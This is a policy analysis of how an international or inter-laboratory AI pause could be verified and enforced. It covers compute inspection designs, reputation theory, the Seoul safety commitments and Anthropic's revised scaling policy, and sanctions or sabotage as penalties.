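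People may be the best source of information about small or hidden sites, since anyone who helps build, supply or run a secret data centre could report it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) takes as a model the American programme that rewards people who report securities fraud. The programme pays them 10–30% of the money the regulator collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add secure reporting channels and asylum for informants' families. These measures could start quickly, but smaller projects employ fewer people who might report a violation.

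If governments track all new chip production, they need to search thoroughly for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. After that, no new chips can reach a hidden site, and any chips the search missed gradually wear out.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors who know where a chip is still have to find out what it is doing. The same chips can serve customers, which both proposals allow, or train a forbidden model. Patterns of power use and network traffic inside the data centre can help to distinguish training from inference. Inspectors can also test the developer's record of a training run by repeating parts of the run. But *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a developer's compute totals are not enough to rule out covert work, whether they give the overall size of a training run or the split between training and inference.

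Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a system that keeps a tamper-proof record of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. It works in four steps:

1. A device on every data cable between the cluster and the outside world copies the traffic.
2. The device turns each piece of traffic into a hash, a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
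3. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a separate, secure facility. Substituted data would produce a different hash.
4. That facility repeats the declared computation and checks whether it gives the recorded output and follows the rules. The inspector learns the result without seeing the data.

Random checks can detect false records even if they cover a tiny part of the traffic. If a fraction p of the records is false and an inspector checks k records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 checks, the inspector has a 96% chance of detecting an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are in total. If only one record in 10,000 is false, the chance falls to 27%, and the inspector needs ten times as many checks to get back to 96%.

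The design also avoids an old problem with inspection equipment, each side's suspicion of the other's electronics, because neither side has to trust a chip the other made. Optical splitters let the operator read every signal sent to the inspector and confirm that it contains only hashes.

Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the device only stops the results of a secret computation from leaving the cluster through the cables, not the computation itself. Somebody has to watch the building for other ways out, and the secure facility has to repeat AI computations exactly, which is difficult. The device does not address undeclared data centres. It is still only a design, although they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

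The whole verification system would take longer. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, finds that states could probably verify rules for data centres within a few years with a serious effort. One scheme would need special hardware in the data centres and a jointly verified facility for the private checks. Astral Codex Ten estimates that preparation would take one to two years. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a group that builds such tools, calls for a team of testers to attack the equipment and publish its failures.

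Chipmakers could also build controls into their chips. A chip might work only with a current licence, limit how fast it exchanges data with other chips, or shut down on command. Such controls would reduce the need for inspectors, but Cankaya and colleagues cite research which found that no single technique can assure a government that a capable adversary has not tampered with a chip during design or manufacture.

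Using several different checks is safer than relying on one. Researchers have proposed up to six largely independent checks, using chip features, separate monitoring devices and staff reports. If six fully independent checks each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, a violator would escape them all less than 2% of the time. Real checks are not fully independent, because a government that obstructs access to a site weakens several of them at once.

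If monitoring fails or the parties do not trust it, they can switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that no power reaches them. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as reliable for any site that inspectors know about. But a shutdown also ends the income from serving customers, so better monitoring is worth paying for even if it is no safer than a shutdown.

### Checking research

A compute cap alone would not stop progress, so Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well. In a later paper, Scher examines how inspectors could check compliance with such a restriction, but leaves open which research it should cover. He lists 28 mechanisms, five of which help prevent violations but are not verification in the usual sense.

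| Target | Number of mechanisms | Examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants | Research can leave few traces |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, registration of research plans | Cover only known organisations |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, screening of requests to AI models | Miss chips outside monitoring |
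| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security at AI companies | Do not show whether anyone is complying |

Compliance is hard to check because experiments can be small. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest cluster the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

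The task is easier than this implies for two reasons. First, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a serious project eventually needs enough compute to attract attention. If it uses a monitored cluster, inspectors who review the training code can look for methods that nobody has published or declared. Second, few people can advance the frontier. Scher thinks the number is plausibly in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for inspectors to interview those most likely to be involved. He guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

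Many of the methods for checking compliance have precedents in other fields. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff. The convention also lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the inspected state cannot refuse. No government has demanded such an inspection, so we don't know how well these inspections would work against a powerful state.

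Resident auditors and shared records would also suit an understanding between laboratories. Laboratories have no spies or search warrants to check on each other, but they are known organisations with many employees, and most of their work is recorded in code and computing logs.

Scher thinks that whistleblowers and intelligence services would be the best way to find secret projects, and that automated reviews of code and AI use would be the best way to monitor declared organisations. Whistleblower schemes and interviews could begin soon, while most checks on how chips are used need more development. Some of these powers would be dangerous if abused. For example, a government could use the monitoring of researchers to suppress legitimate science or political opposition.

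AI systems that do research themselves would make interviews with human experts less useful for checking compliance, because a secret project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. But monitoring AI systems intensively would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people that way.

### Better algorithms make violations smaller

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The next table shows how this would reduce the number of chips needed for a violation that takes 100,000 H100s today, assuming the same training time and type of chip.

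| Chips needed for the violation | Time until then at 3 times a year | Time until then at 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (about the limit for satellites) | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 100 | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 16 (the draft treaty's limit) | 8.0 years | 2.1 years |

The range is too wide for negotiators to know how long they have, but at either rate, a search that works when the agreement begins will later stop working. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit on training, and each reduction would bring more buildings and people under inspection. Gan's response window also shrinks during a pause, so inspectors would have less time to find smaller targets.

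Restrictions on research are meant to slow the decline in the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. Plan A instead relies on finishing before that decline makes the agreement unworkable. A contributor to the plan writes on Astral Codex Ten that once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous model, no agreement between distrustful countries can work, because anyone could be hiding a few of them.

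Another risk is distributed training, which spreads one training run across many small sites. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful decentralised run so far reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. Plan A estimates that a frontier run on consumer hardware would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret. Better methods would lower that share.

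The limits also have to work before anyone trains a dangerous model. A developer may need 100,000 chips to train a model but only a few to run it. Barnett argues that deleting a dangerous model would not be enough, since its owner could not prove to other governments that no copies were left. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable disk. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to monitor inference as well as training, on clusters far smaller than any they can now find.

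### Secrets that inspection can expose

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) explains why states often fail to agree on limits that would benefit both sides. Each state must see enough of the other's activities to confirm that the other is complying. But this access may also expose information that weakens the inspected state's security, such as where its forces are vulnerable. If the minimum inspection that would satisfy one state reveals too much about the other, they cannot reach an agreement.

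Even a little exposure of secrets during inspections might make a country prefer racing. By Gan's figures, restraint is worth only 0.64 more to each country than racing at the start of a pause, after monitoring costs, and 0.30 more a year later. If inspections also exposed secrets worth more to a country than this margin, it would rather race.

Compliance in AI training looks hard to check because inspections could expose secrets. A single data centre may hold a company's models, its customers' private data and military work, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of the treaty they propose. Laboratories also face a commercial risk, because a rival that could inspect a training run closely enough to confirm its size might learn how to copy it. An independent auditor could reduce that risk.

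Methods that show compliance without revealing content could remove much of the conflict at declared sites. An inspector can use hashes and a secure facility to confirm that a data centre ran only what its owner declared, without seeing any model or customer request. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar design in which confidential data never leave the building, even encrypted, and only information the parties agreed on in advance comes out. Older arms control had few such options, because inspectors had to see missiles to count them.

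These methods are less useful for other parts of the system. Declaring every large data centre gives a rival a list of targets and a measure of national computing power, however well the contents are protected. Interviews with researchers can reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. Searching for undeclared chips is harder still, because inspectors cannot use hashes to check a building they have not entered, and a suspicious government will most want to inspect the sites its rival guards most closely.

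Military sites are the clearest example. Barnett expects that governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres or classified research programmes. He notes that this causes trouble even if nothing forbidden is happening there, because other states still need to confirm that. Exempting these sites would protect their secrets, but each government could still suspect the other of training forbidden models there. Inspectors might instead be able to check only that a military site was too small, or had too little power, to train a forbidden model, but that assurance would weaken as algorithms improved.

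## Reputation as a reason to keep promises

Inspections cannot settle every doubt, so a government will also judge an AI agreement by how well the other side has kept past promises. A party that breaks its promise can face more than the victim's retaliation, because states and companies outside the agreement may become less willing to deal with it.

### How observers draw conclusions

Observers can't see a party's intentions, so they judge from its conduct how reliable it is. Suppose they think a government is equally likely to be reliable or opportunistic. A reliable government keeps 95% of its promises, while an opportunist keeps 60% and breaks the rest when that serves its interests. If the government keeps a promise, the observers' estimate that it is reliable should rise from 50% to 61%. If it breaks one, the estimate should fall to 11%, and the government would have to keep its next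 five promises to get back above 50%. The numbers are invented, but observers will always learn more from a breach than from a kept promise if even opportunists keep their word most of the time.

A state that comes to think a partner is unreliable may later refuse to deal with it, insist on more inspection, or offer less in return.

Each government knows more about its own intentions than its partners do. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, compares this problem with the market for used cars. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer less for all of them, and owners of good cars may not sell. A dealer with a good reputation can charge more because buyers believe what the dealer tells them.

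Keohane argued that reputation gives states a reason to keep agreements that no higher authority can enforce, because a bad reputation harms only the state that breaks its promise. Retaliation is unreliable because it also hurts the state that retaliates, and a violation that harms many states slightly may give none of them enough reason to act. When he wrote, the members of GATT, the postwar trade agreement, had used its provisions for retaliation only once, and without effect. Fear of setting a bad precedent is also a weak reason to comply, because the harm from a precedent is spread over everyone.

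Reputation gives states a reason to keep promises only if new issues keep arising, states watch each other's behaviour, and they judge future agreements by past compliance. Keohane adds in a note that violations must not be secret and that the other states must still be able to respond effectively. He also thinks open governments have an advantage, despite American officials' complaints about leaks, because a government that hides how it makes decisions may be unable to convince others that it means to comply, even when it does. In an AI agreement, such secrecy would handicap Beijing and any laboratory that hides its research plans.

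### Evidence from lending to governments

Foreign investors can rarely force a government to repay a loan, yet governments usually repay. In *Reputation and International Cooperation*, Tomz (2007) draws on three centuries of lending to argue that governments repay largely to protect their reputation with investors. His theory covers how investors treat first-time borrowers and how access to credit changes as a borrower's record grows. A government's reputation rises or falls when it does something investors didn't expect, so a repayment they expected changes it little.

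Reputation probably gives governments a stronger reason to repay loans than to keep AI agreements. A default is public, and a government that defaults will probably want to borrow again. A breakout from an AI agreement may stay hidden, and a government that expects to win the race by breaking out may not care about the next agreement.

A good record can also mislead. In *Reputation and Sovereign Default*, Amador and Phelan model a government that switches between two hidden types, one that can't default and one that can default at any time. The second type borrows exactly as the first would, so lenders can't tell which type they face until the government defaults. In a related model by the economist Joel Sobel, a party builds trust by keeping its promises when the stakes are low and exploits that trust when the stakes are high. The stakes in AI rise as systems become more capable, so a government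 could keep many small promises and then break the most important one.

### One reputation or several

Keohane's argument is strongest if breaching any one agreement damages a state's standing in all of them. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, doubt that it does. States comply at very different rates with different treaties, and their partners have good reason to notice. The United States was behind on its dues to the United Nations but had paid its bills to NATO, and officials in each organisation considered only its record with their own. NATO countries also cooperated against Slobodan Milosevic's Yugoslavia during a trade dispute with one another over bananas.

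Downs and Jones trace most violations to changes in the burden of complying. A recession, for example, makes a trade agreement harder to keep but may have no effect on an arms treaty. They conclude that a breach should lower trust only in agreements that similar events make harder to keep and that the violator values no more than the one it broke. A state that abandons an agreement when it becomes harder to keep would also abandon a less valuable one under the same pressure, but it might keep a more valuable one.

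If countries have separate reputations for different kinds of agreement, a country's record on trade or fishing is little help in predicting whether it would keep an AI agreement. The United States and China would have to build trust through AI agreements themselves, perhaps starting with one to notify each other of incidents. Breaking a major AI agreement would damage trust in less important agreements that a country would be tempted to break for the same reasons, such as limits on military uses of AI, but probably not in other agreements.

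States sometimes punish a violation in one field by withdrawing cooperation in another. Downs and Jones regard this as coercion, because the states imposing the penalty are trying to change the violator's behaviour and do not expect the violator to break its other agreements. A trade sanction after an AI breakout would therefore depend on other governments' willingness to bear its cost, like any other form of retaliation.

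### Character or circumstance

Observers might also draw the wrong lesson from a violation or an act of restraint. In *Reputation and International Politics*, Mercer (1996) studied reputation for resolve, meaning a state's willingness to risk war. He argues that leaders explain a rival's conduct by its character when they dislike what it did and by its circumstances when they welcome it. If a rival backs down, they credit the situation, so the rival does not get a reputation for weakness. Mercer writes that leaders in the crises before the First World War and around the Korean War worried about their reputations, often mistakenly (quoted in Appel 2013, *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line*).

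If this also applies to restraint in AI, rivals would struggle to earn each other's trust and could easily lose it. Washington would probably attribute a Chinese pause to China's shortage of chips, but a Chinese breakout to the nature of the Chinese government. If an American pause coincided with an accident, Beijing might likewise attribute the pause to the accident. A pause would be more convincing if the country were clearly able to race.

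*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) challenges Mercer's conclusion with data on 2,332 military disputes between 1816 and 2001. A country that had backed down the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not backed down for ten years. It was only about 60% more likely to be challenged by a country that had not been its opponent in the earlier dispute, so countries seem to learn from disputes they were not involved in, but less than from their own. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo suggest that Mercer and others missed the effect because they looked at what leaders said during crises, when the rival's record had already shaped leaders' views of what it wanted. Argentina's foreign minister, for example, concluded from Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia that it would not fight for the Falkland Islands.

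The same data give some support to Downs and Jones. A country that had backed down over territory was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Backing down over other matters had a much smaller and statistically uncertain effect on such challenges.

Resolve and reliability are different qualities, and an AI agreement needs both. A government that ignored clear signs of a breakout might keep its reputation for reliability but lose its reputation for resolve, and so invite further violations.

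### What a reputation is worth in an AI race

The arithmetic of repeated dealings can include reputation. Suppose that after a breakout a country loses L in every later round, because others trust it less in trade, finance and diplomacy. As before, q is the chance that one breakout wins the contest for good. Restraint can then last if

δ ≥ (T − C)/[(1 − q)(T − R) + L].

This assumes that a winner also suffers the loss. A winner might be so powerful that everyone has to deal with it anyway. In that case the loss counts only if the breakout fails, and (1 − q)L replaces L. The table uses Gan's payoffs and sets L at 0.5, a fifth of the value of mutual restraint.

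| Chance that a breakout wins for good | Discount factor needed without reputation | With a loss only if the breakout fails | With a loss in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 70% | Impossible | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80% | Impossible | Impossible | 0.74 |

Reputation therefore helps to keep promises in many situations, but it fails when breaking one can win a large and permanent advantage and the winner can ignore what others think.

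Secrecy also weakens reputation as a reason to keep promises. If only half of all breakouts came to light, the expected loss of reputation would be half as large. But other countries can still decide to trust the violator less after the response window has closed, when it is too late to retaliate.

A party that breaks a promise loses more if it also trades with and borrows from the other parties, or needs the same partners as they do. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on security policy, cites research showing that countries that keep their alliance commitments attract more partners and get better terms. Export controls weaken this incentive, because each time the United States cuts China off from another kind of chip, China has less trade left to lose by breaking its word.

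Changes of government can also reduce the loss from breaking a promise. A leader near the end of a term may take the benefit and leave the damage to a successor, and a new government can say that it never made the promise. But observers may not accept that excuse. In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data, the effect of backing down was statistically indistinguishable whether or not the leader responsible was still in power.

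### The people who judge a laboratory

Like a state, a laboratory can have several reputations, because its customers, staff, investors and regulators all judge its promises but want different things from it. Customers mainly learn whether its models work and what they cost, so most have little reason to leave if it weakens a promise about future training. Employees see more of what happens inside the laboratory, and the best of them can easily move to a rival. Supporters of voluntary safety policies hoped that companies would compete on safety to attract such employees and win public trust.

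Investors may want caution if they fear a ruinous accident, or speed if they fear losing the market. Regulators can respond to broken promises with binding rules, but these may apply to every laboratory, including those that kept their word. Keohane saw an advantage in reputation because the cost of a bad one falls on the violator, but under such rules the other laboratories would share that cost.

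### The Seoul commitments

The broadest test so far began on 21 May 2024, when the UK Government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it considered intolerable and how it would stay below those thresholds. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a system if it could not keep the risks below them. The details were due before a summit in France in early 2025. According to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024), the British government said the promise not to develop or deploy such systems applied "in the most extreme circumstances".

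Whether a company has published a policy is easy to check. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies in December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025), none of them Chinese. At least eight signatories had still not published one, many months after the deadline. METR also notes that several companies had begun publishing such policies in September 2023, so the Seoul pledge can't have prompted all of them.

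Checking whether companies follow their policies is much harder. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reviewed the Seoul promises in February 2025 and found that companies had fallen short. It warned that they could gain a reputation for safety by making promises they then fail to keep. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), an Australian government edition of a report by independent experts, describes implementation as mixed.

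Outsiders have learned even less about the companies from the promise to stop. Each company decides which risks are intolerable and whether its safeguards are good enough, so when a company carries on, outsiders can't tell whether the danger was low or the company ignored a serious one.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more capable models, Anthropic once promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

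In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader gains nothing by slowing down if its rival keeps racing.

But under the new rule the promise lapses when a competitor is close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. The leading American laboratories are close to one another, so the rule might seldom require a pause. If they all adopted it, none would pause in a tight race, even if all of them would prefer a joint pause. A promise to pause if the others do would avoid this outcome without requiring any laboratory to slow down alone.

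The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which Anthropic signed. According to Freshfields' summary, the pledge has no exception for competition. But because Anthropic sets its own thresholds, it would be difficult to show that it had broken the pledge.

It is unclear how much the policy change hurt Anthropic, because its sales and hiring also depend on the quality of its models. Observers may conclude that Anthropic cares less about safety than it claimed, or that any company would have done the same with rivals so close. Anthropic at least changed its policy openly, so others could stop relying on the promise before it was tested. Even so, its rivals now have less reason to believe any promise that a laboratory can rewrite on its own.

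### What makes a promise informative

A promise helps observers judge a party only if reliable and opportunistic parties differ in how likely they are to keep it. In the table, observers again start with a 50% estimate that a party is reliable, and reliable parties keep each promise 95% of the time.

| Type of promise | How often an opportunist keeps it | Estimate if the party seems to comply | Estimate if it seems to cheat |
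|---|---|---|---|
| Costs nothing to keep | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Moderately costly and clear | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Moderately costly but vague, so observers misjudge compliance 30% of the time | 60% | 56% | 41% |
| Very costly and clear | 20% | 83% | 6% |

Vagueness in a promise mostly protects the party that breaks it. After an apparent breach, observers still think there is a 41% chance that the party is reliable if the promise was vague, compared with 11% if it was clear. A promise not to train above a stated amount of compute before a stated date leaves much less doubt about whether it was broken than a promise to stop when risks become "intolerable".

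Precise terms help only if someone measures compliance and publishes the results. Keohane thinks international institutions are useful partly because they set standards for judging conduct and provide a place to discuss it. Without shared measurements, each government or laboratory would judge its rivals by its own evidence, and a violator could dismiss an accusation as self-interested.

The form of a promise also matters. According to Brewster, Andrew Guzman's *How International Law Works* argues that states use law to put up their reputation as collateral. On this view, a state stakes more of its reputation on a treaty than on a joint statement, and a company would stake more on a contract than on a policy it can revise.

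A promise is most informative if keeping it harms an opportunist more than it harms a reliable party. A promise to admit outside evaluators comes close to meeting this condition, because every laboratory that admits them risks exposing commercial secrets, but one that is secretly racing also risks revealing that it is racing.

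## Rewards, penalties and terms of exit

Fear of a bad reputation is a weak deterrent if a party could win the contest permanently by breaking out of the agreement. Other states or laboratories can encourage restraint by rewarding parties that comply or penalising those that don't. Whether these rewards and penalties are needed depends on why parties break their promises, and scholars of international law disagree about that.

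### Help or punishment

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states generally try to keep their treaties. They concede that nobody can prove this, since it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for Turkey's border against its invasion of Kuwait, but they give three reasons to believe it. Officials have too little time to keep recalculating whether each obligation is still worth keeping, so they follow the rule. Long negotiations have fitted the treaty to its members' interests. Governments also feel bound by law. For example, if the Soviet Union had built missile defences in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States would have reacted with hostility across the board, whereas its response would have been limited if no treaty had banned them.

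Chayes and Chayes argue that most violations come from vague wording, a lack of capacity, or economic and social changes that a government can't control. They recommend clearer rules, better ways to settle disputes, and financial and technical help. They consider sanctions costly and hard to organise, and doubt that they work.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that states comply because most treaties require little of them. They compare the opposing argument to a school official's reasoning. The official hears orchestras play few wrong notes after cutting their rehearsals by three quarters, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and avoid those they expect members to break.

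Downs and colleagues measure the depth of a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By this standard, many arms treaties were shallow. The second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty, for example, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. In a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cuts deepen.

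The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is an example of a deep agreement with weak enforcement. It limited the size of warships, and members cheated on purpose. A Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit. Neither clearer wording nor technical help would have prevented this.

Both arguments apply to AI, but to different promises. Reporting incidents requires little sacrifice, and a government that fails to do so may lack the staff to investigate them. A long pause requires a country to give up gains, so help alone is unlikely to sustain it. The dispute matters less for laboratories within one country, because their government can both help and fine them.

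### Why a long future can delay agreement

Before anyone can enforce an agreement, the parties have to choose its terms. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models bargaining and enforcement together. In the model, two states prefer either of two deals to no deal, but each wants the deal that favours it and holds out, hoping the other will give in. Once they agree, they move to the enforcement step, which is a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

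If the states care more about the future, they can enforce more deals, as in the earlier arithmetic. But the better deal also becomes more valuable, because its benefits last, and waiting for it costs less. If both deals are enforceable and the states do not settle at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x and y are one state's shares under the two deals, r is the rate at which both states discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are what each loses per year without a deal. Suppose the choice is between a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split, and each state loses 0.5 a year without a deal. At a discount rate of 20% a year, the expected delay is about seven months. At 5%, it is more than two years.

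This is a serious problem for AI because the race continues while the parties negotiate. The United States would probably want a pause that preserved its lead, while China would want one that let it catch up. Greater fear of the race would help them agree sooner. If each state lost 2 a year without a deal instead of 0.5, the expected delay at a 5% discount rate would fall to ten months.

Fearon also finds that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will be short-lived. This favours starting with a short pause, unless both sides expect its terms to become the model for every later pause.

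### How large a reward or penalty must be

In Gan's game, the only penalty for a breakout is the race that follows. The table uses Gan's formulas and illustrative payoffs but adds a further penalty for a country that is caught. The last column gives the shortest response window at which the agreement is still worth the cost of monitoring.

| Further penalty | Chance of detection needed | Shortest workable response window |
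|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 6.9 months |
| 0.5 | 26% | 5.4 months |
| 1.0 | 22% | 4.4 months |
| 2.0 | 17% | 3.3 months |

A penalty of 0.5, a fifth of the value of mutual restraint, would let the agreement last almost to month 26 instead of month 19. As Downs and colleagues point out, the violator only has to lose at least as much from the penalty as it could gain from the violation. The penalty doesn't have to match the harm done.

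A reward that stops when a country is caught cheating deters cheating as much as a penalty of the same size. But someone has to pay the reward every year the agreement holds, whereas a penalty costs nothing until someone imposes it. The threat to stop a reward is usually more credible, because stopping it saves the giver money, while most sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them.

### Chips, models and shared gains

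Advanced chips are the most obvious reward that Washington could offer Beijing, and they would cost the United States little money because chipmakers would gain from the sales. But China could use the chips for a breakout. In the earlier figures, even a modest increase in the follower's own research could end Gan's agreement in month 8 instead of month 19. The reward would then do more harm than good unless the chips went to data centres that inspectors could monitor and either side could halt.

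Access to American models would be easier to withdraw, because the company that runs a model can stop serving a customer at once. But the access could still help the follower copy the leader's methods.

Governments can also use access to chips as a penalty, by imposing export controls. Chip suppliers lose sales, and their governments have to stop smuggling and make sure allied suppliers comply. The threat is credible because the United States already restricts chip sales to China, but controls that stay in place whatever China does give it no reason to comply. Washington would therefore have to offer to relax them and be ready to restore them. Chip controls could punish a Chinese breakout but not an American one, so China would need a different penalty. Tariffs on countries that refuse to join are similarly limited, because they work only if the countries imposing them buy enough of the outsiders'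 exports.

Sharing the gains from AI would reduce the value of winning. In Gan's payoffs, a country that races alone gets control worth 4. If both countries were bound to give the loser of a one-sided race 22% of that control, racing alone would be worth 0.8 × (1 + 3.12) − 0.8 = 2.5, the same as mutual restraint. A country that held back while its rival raced would get 1.3 instead of 0.6, more than the 1.0 it would get by racing too. With any larger share, restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

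A promise to share would be hard to make binding, because a state that had just broken a pause and won would have little reason to honour it. States would have to hand over something in advance, such as part ownership of the companies that would profit. Laboratories could bind themselves more easily, because a court can enforce a contract between them.

### Penalties that take effect automatically

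A victim may hesitate to impose a penalty, and the violator's allies may block it. Negotiators can guard against this by making the penalty apply by default. Under the trade rules in force before 1995, a country accused of a violation could veto retaliation against itself. The World Trade Organization reversed the rule, so retaliation now goes ahead unless every member agrees to stop it. Downs and colleagues argue that members would not have accepted the deeper trade commitments of the time without this change.

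The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar mechanism, called snapback. If a participant reported a serious violation, the United Nations sanctions that the agreement had lifted would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September, although Russia and China tried to delay them.

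Iran, Russia and China declared the step invalid. In November, after the International Atomic Energy Agency's board censured Iran, the Iranian government ended its September arrangement with the agency to resume inspections. The sanctions don't fully explain this, since Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June and Iran had already restricted inspectors. Still, the case shows that a few states can restore a penalty without general consent, but they need other states to apply it.

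An AI agreement could suspend chip sales in the same way after a violation is found. The suspension would depend only on the few countries that make advanced chips and the equipment to produce them, so opponents elsewhere could do less to weaken it. But an automatic penalty leaves less room to correct a false alarm, unless a short consultation comes first.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, discuss a harsher penalty, which is sabotage. They argue that a state racing for dominance in AI endangers its rivals, because it could use a very capable system to dominate them or lose control of the system and put everyone at risk. Rivals may therefore threaten to secretly spoil its training runs, attack its computers or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured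 destruction of nuclear deterrence, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

Sabotage could work where ordinary retaliation fails. As calculated earlier, no amount of patience can sustain restraint if a breakout has an 80% chance of winning permanently. If the victim could sabotage half of the projects that would otherwise win, that chance would fall to 40%, and a discount factor of 0.53 would be enough for restraint to hold.

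Deterrence by sabotage requires the threatened state to find a rival's AI project and be willing to attack it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, says that states need clear red lines that they can monitor, as well as the ability and the will to act when a rival crosses one. It asks whether governments would develop the necessary methods quickly enough, whether they could sabotage a project repeatedly and whether leaders would go through with it. History gives some reason for doubt. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never did so.

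A project must be secure enough to keep its models from terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for a rival state to watch and sabotage it. Security that slows copying, and so lengthens the response window, also makes sabotage harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other covert methods, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Better algorithms would weaken even that threat, because a project that needed only 16 chips could be hidden from a rival's missiles more easily than a large data centre.

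A mistaken attack would also be far worse than a mistaken suspension of chip sales, since the victim might retaliate with force. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by explaining in advance how a state would escalate, building data centres far from cities and making them more transparent to rivals. These measures require some cooperation, so the threat of attack is better suited to supporting an agreement than to replacing one. It is available only to states, because a laboratory that sabotaged a competitor would be committing a crime.

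### When fines and rewards make developers safer

Penalties can also stop work that would have done no harm. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines this by simulating a population of developers that tend to copy the more successful ones. They race in pairs for a prize of 10,000. In the short version of the race, a safe developer needs 100 rounds to finish and pays 1 per round for its precautions. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves 1.5 times as fast. In each round, the two also share an income of 4 in proportion to their speeds. A developer that always ignores safety may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

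| Chance of a setback | Better for the developers as a group | What copying leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

If everyone is unsafe, the prize arrives 1.5 times as fast, but developers keep it only if they avoid a setback. The group benefits if 1.5 × (1 − risk) is more than 1, which means a risk below 33%. The upper limit, above which developers choose safety without a regulator, is much higher because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Against an even mix of opponents, an unsafe developer wins 4.5 times as much prize money per round as a safe one, before allowing for setbacks. A regulator needs to make developers safer only when the risk is between the two limits.

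Ordinary fines do little to deter unsafe development in this race. If a regulator catches an unsafe developer and takes its income for the round, the developer loses at most 4, while a win against a safe opponent is worth an average of 150 per round. Tit for tat doesn't help either, because one unsafe round can decide who gets the prize. An effective penalty would have to take away part of the prize or slow the developer down.

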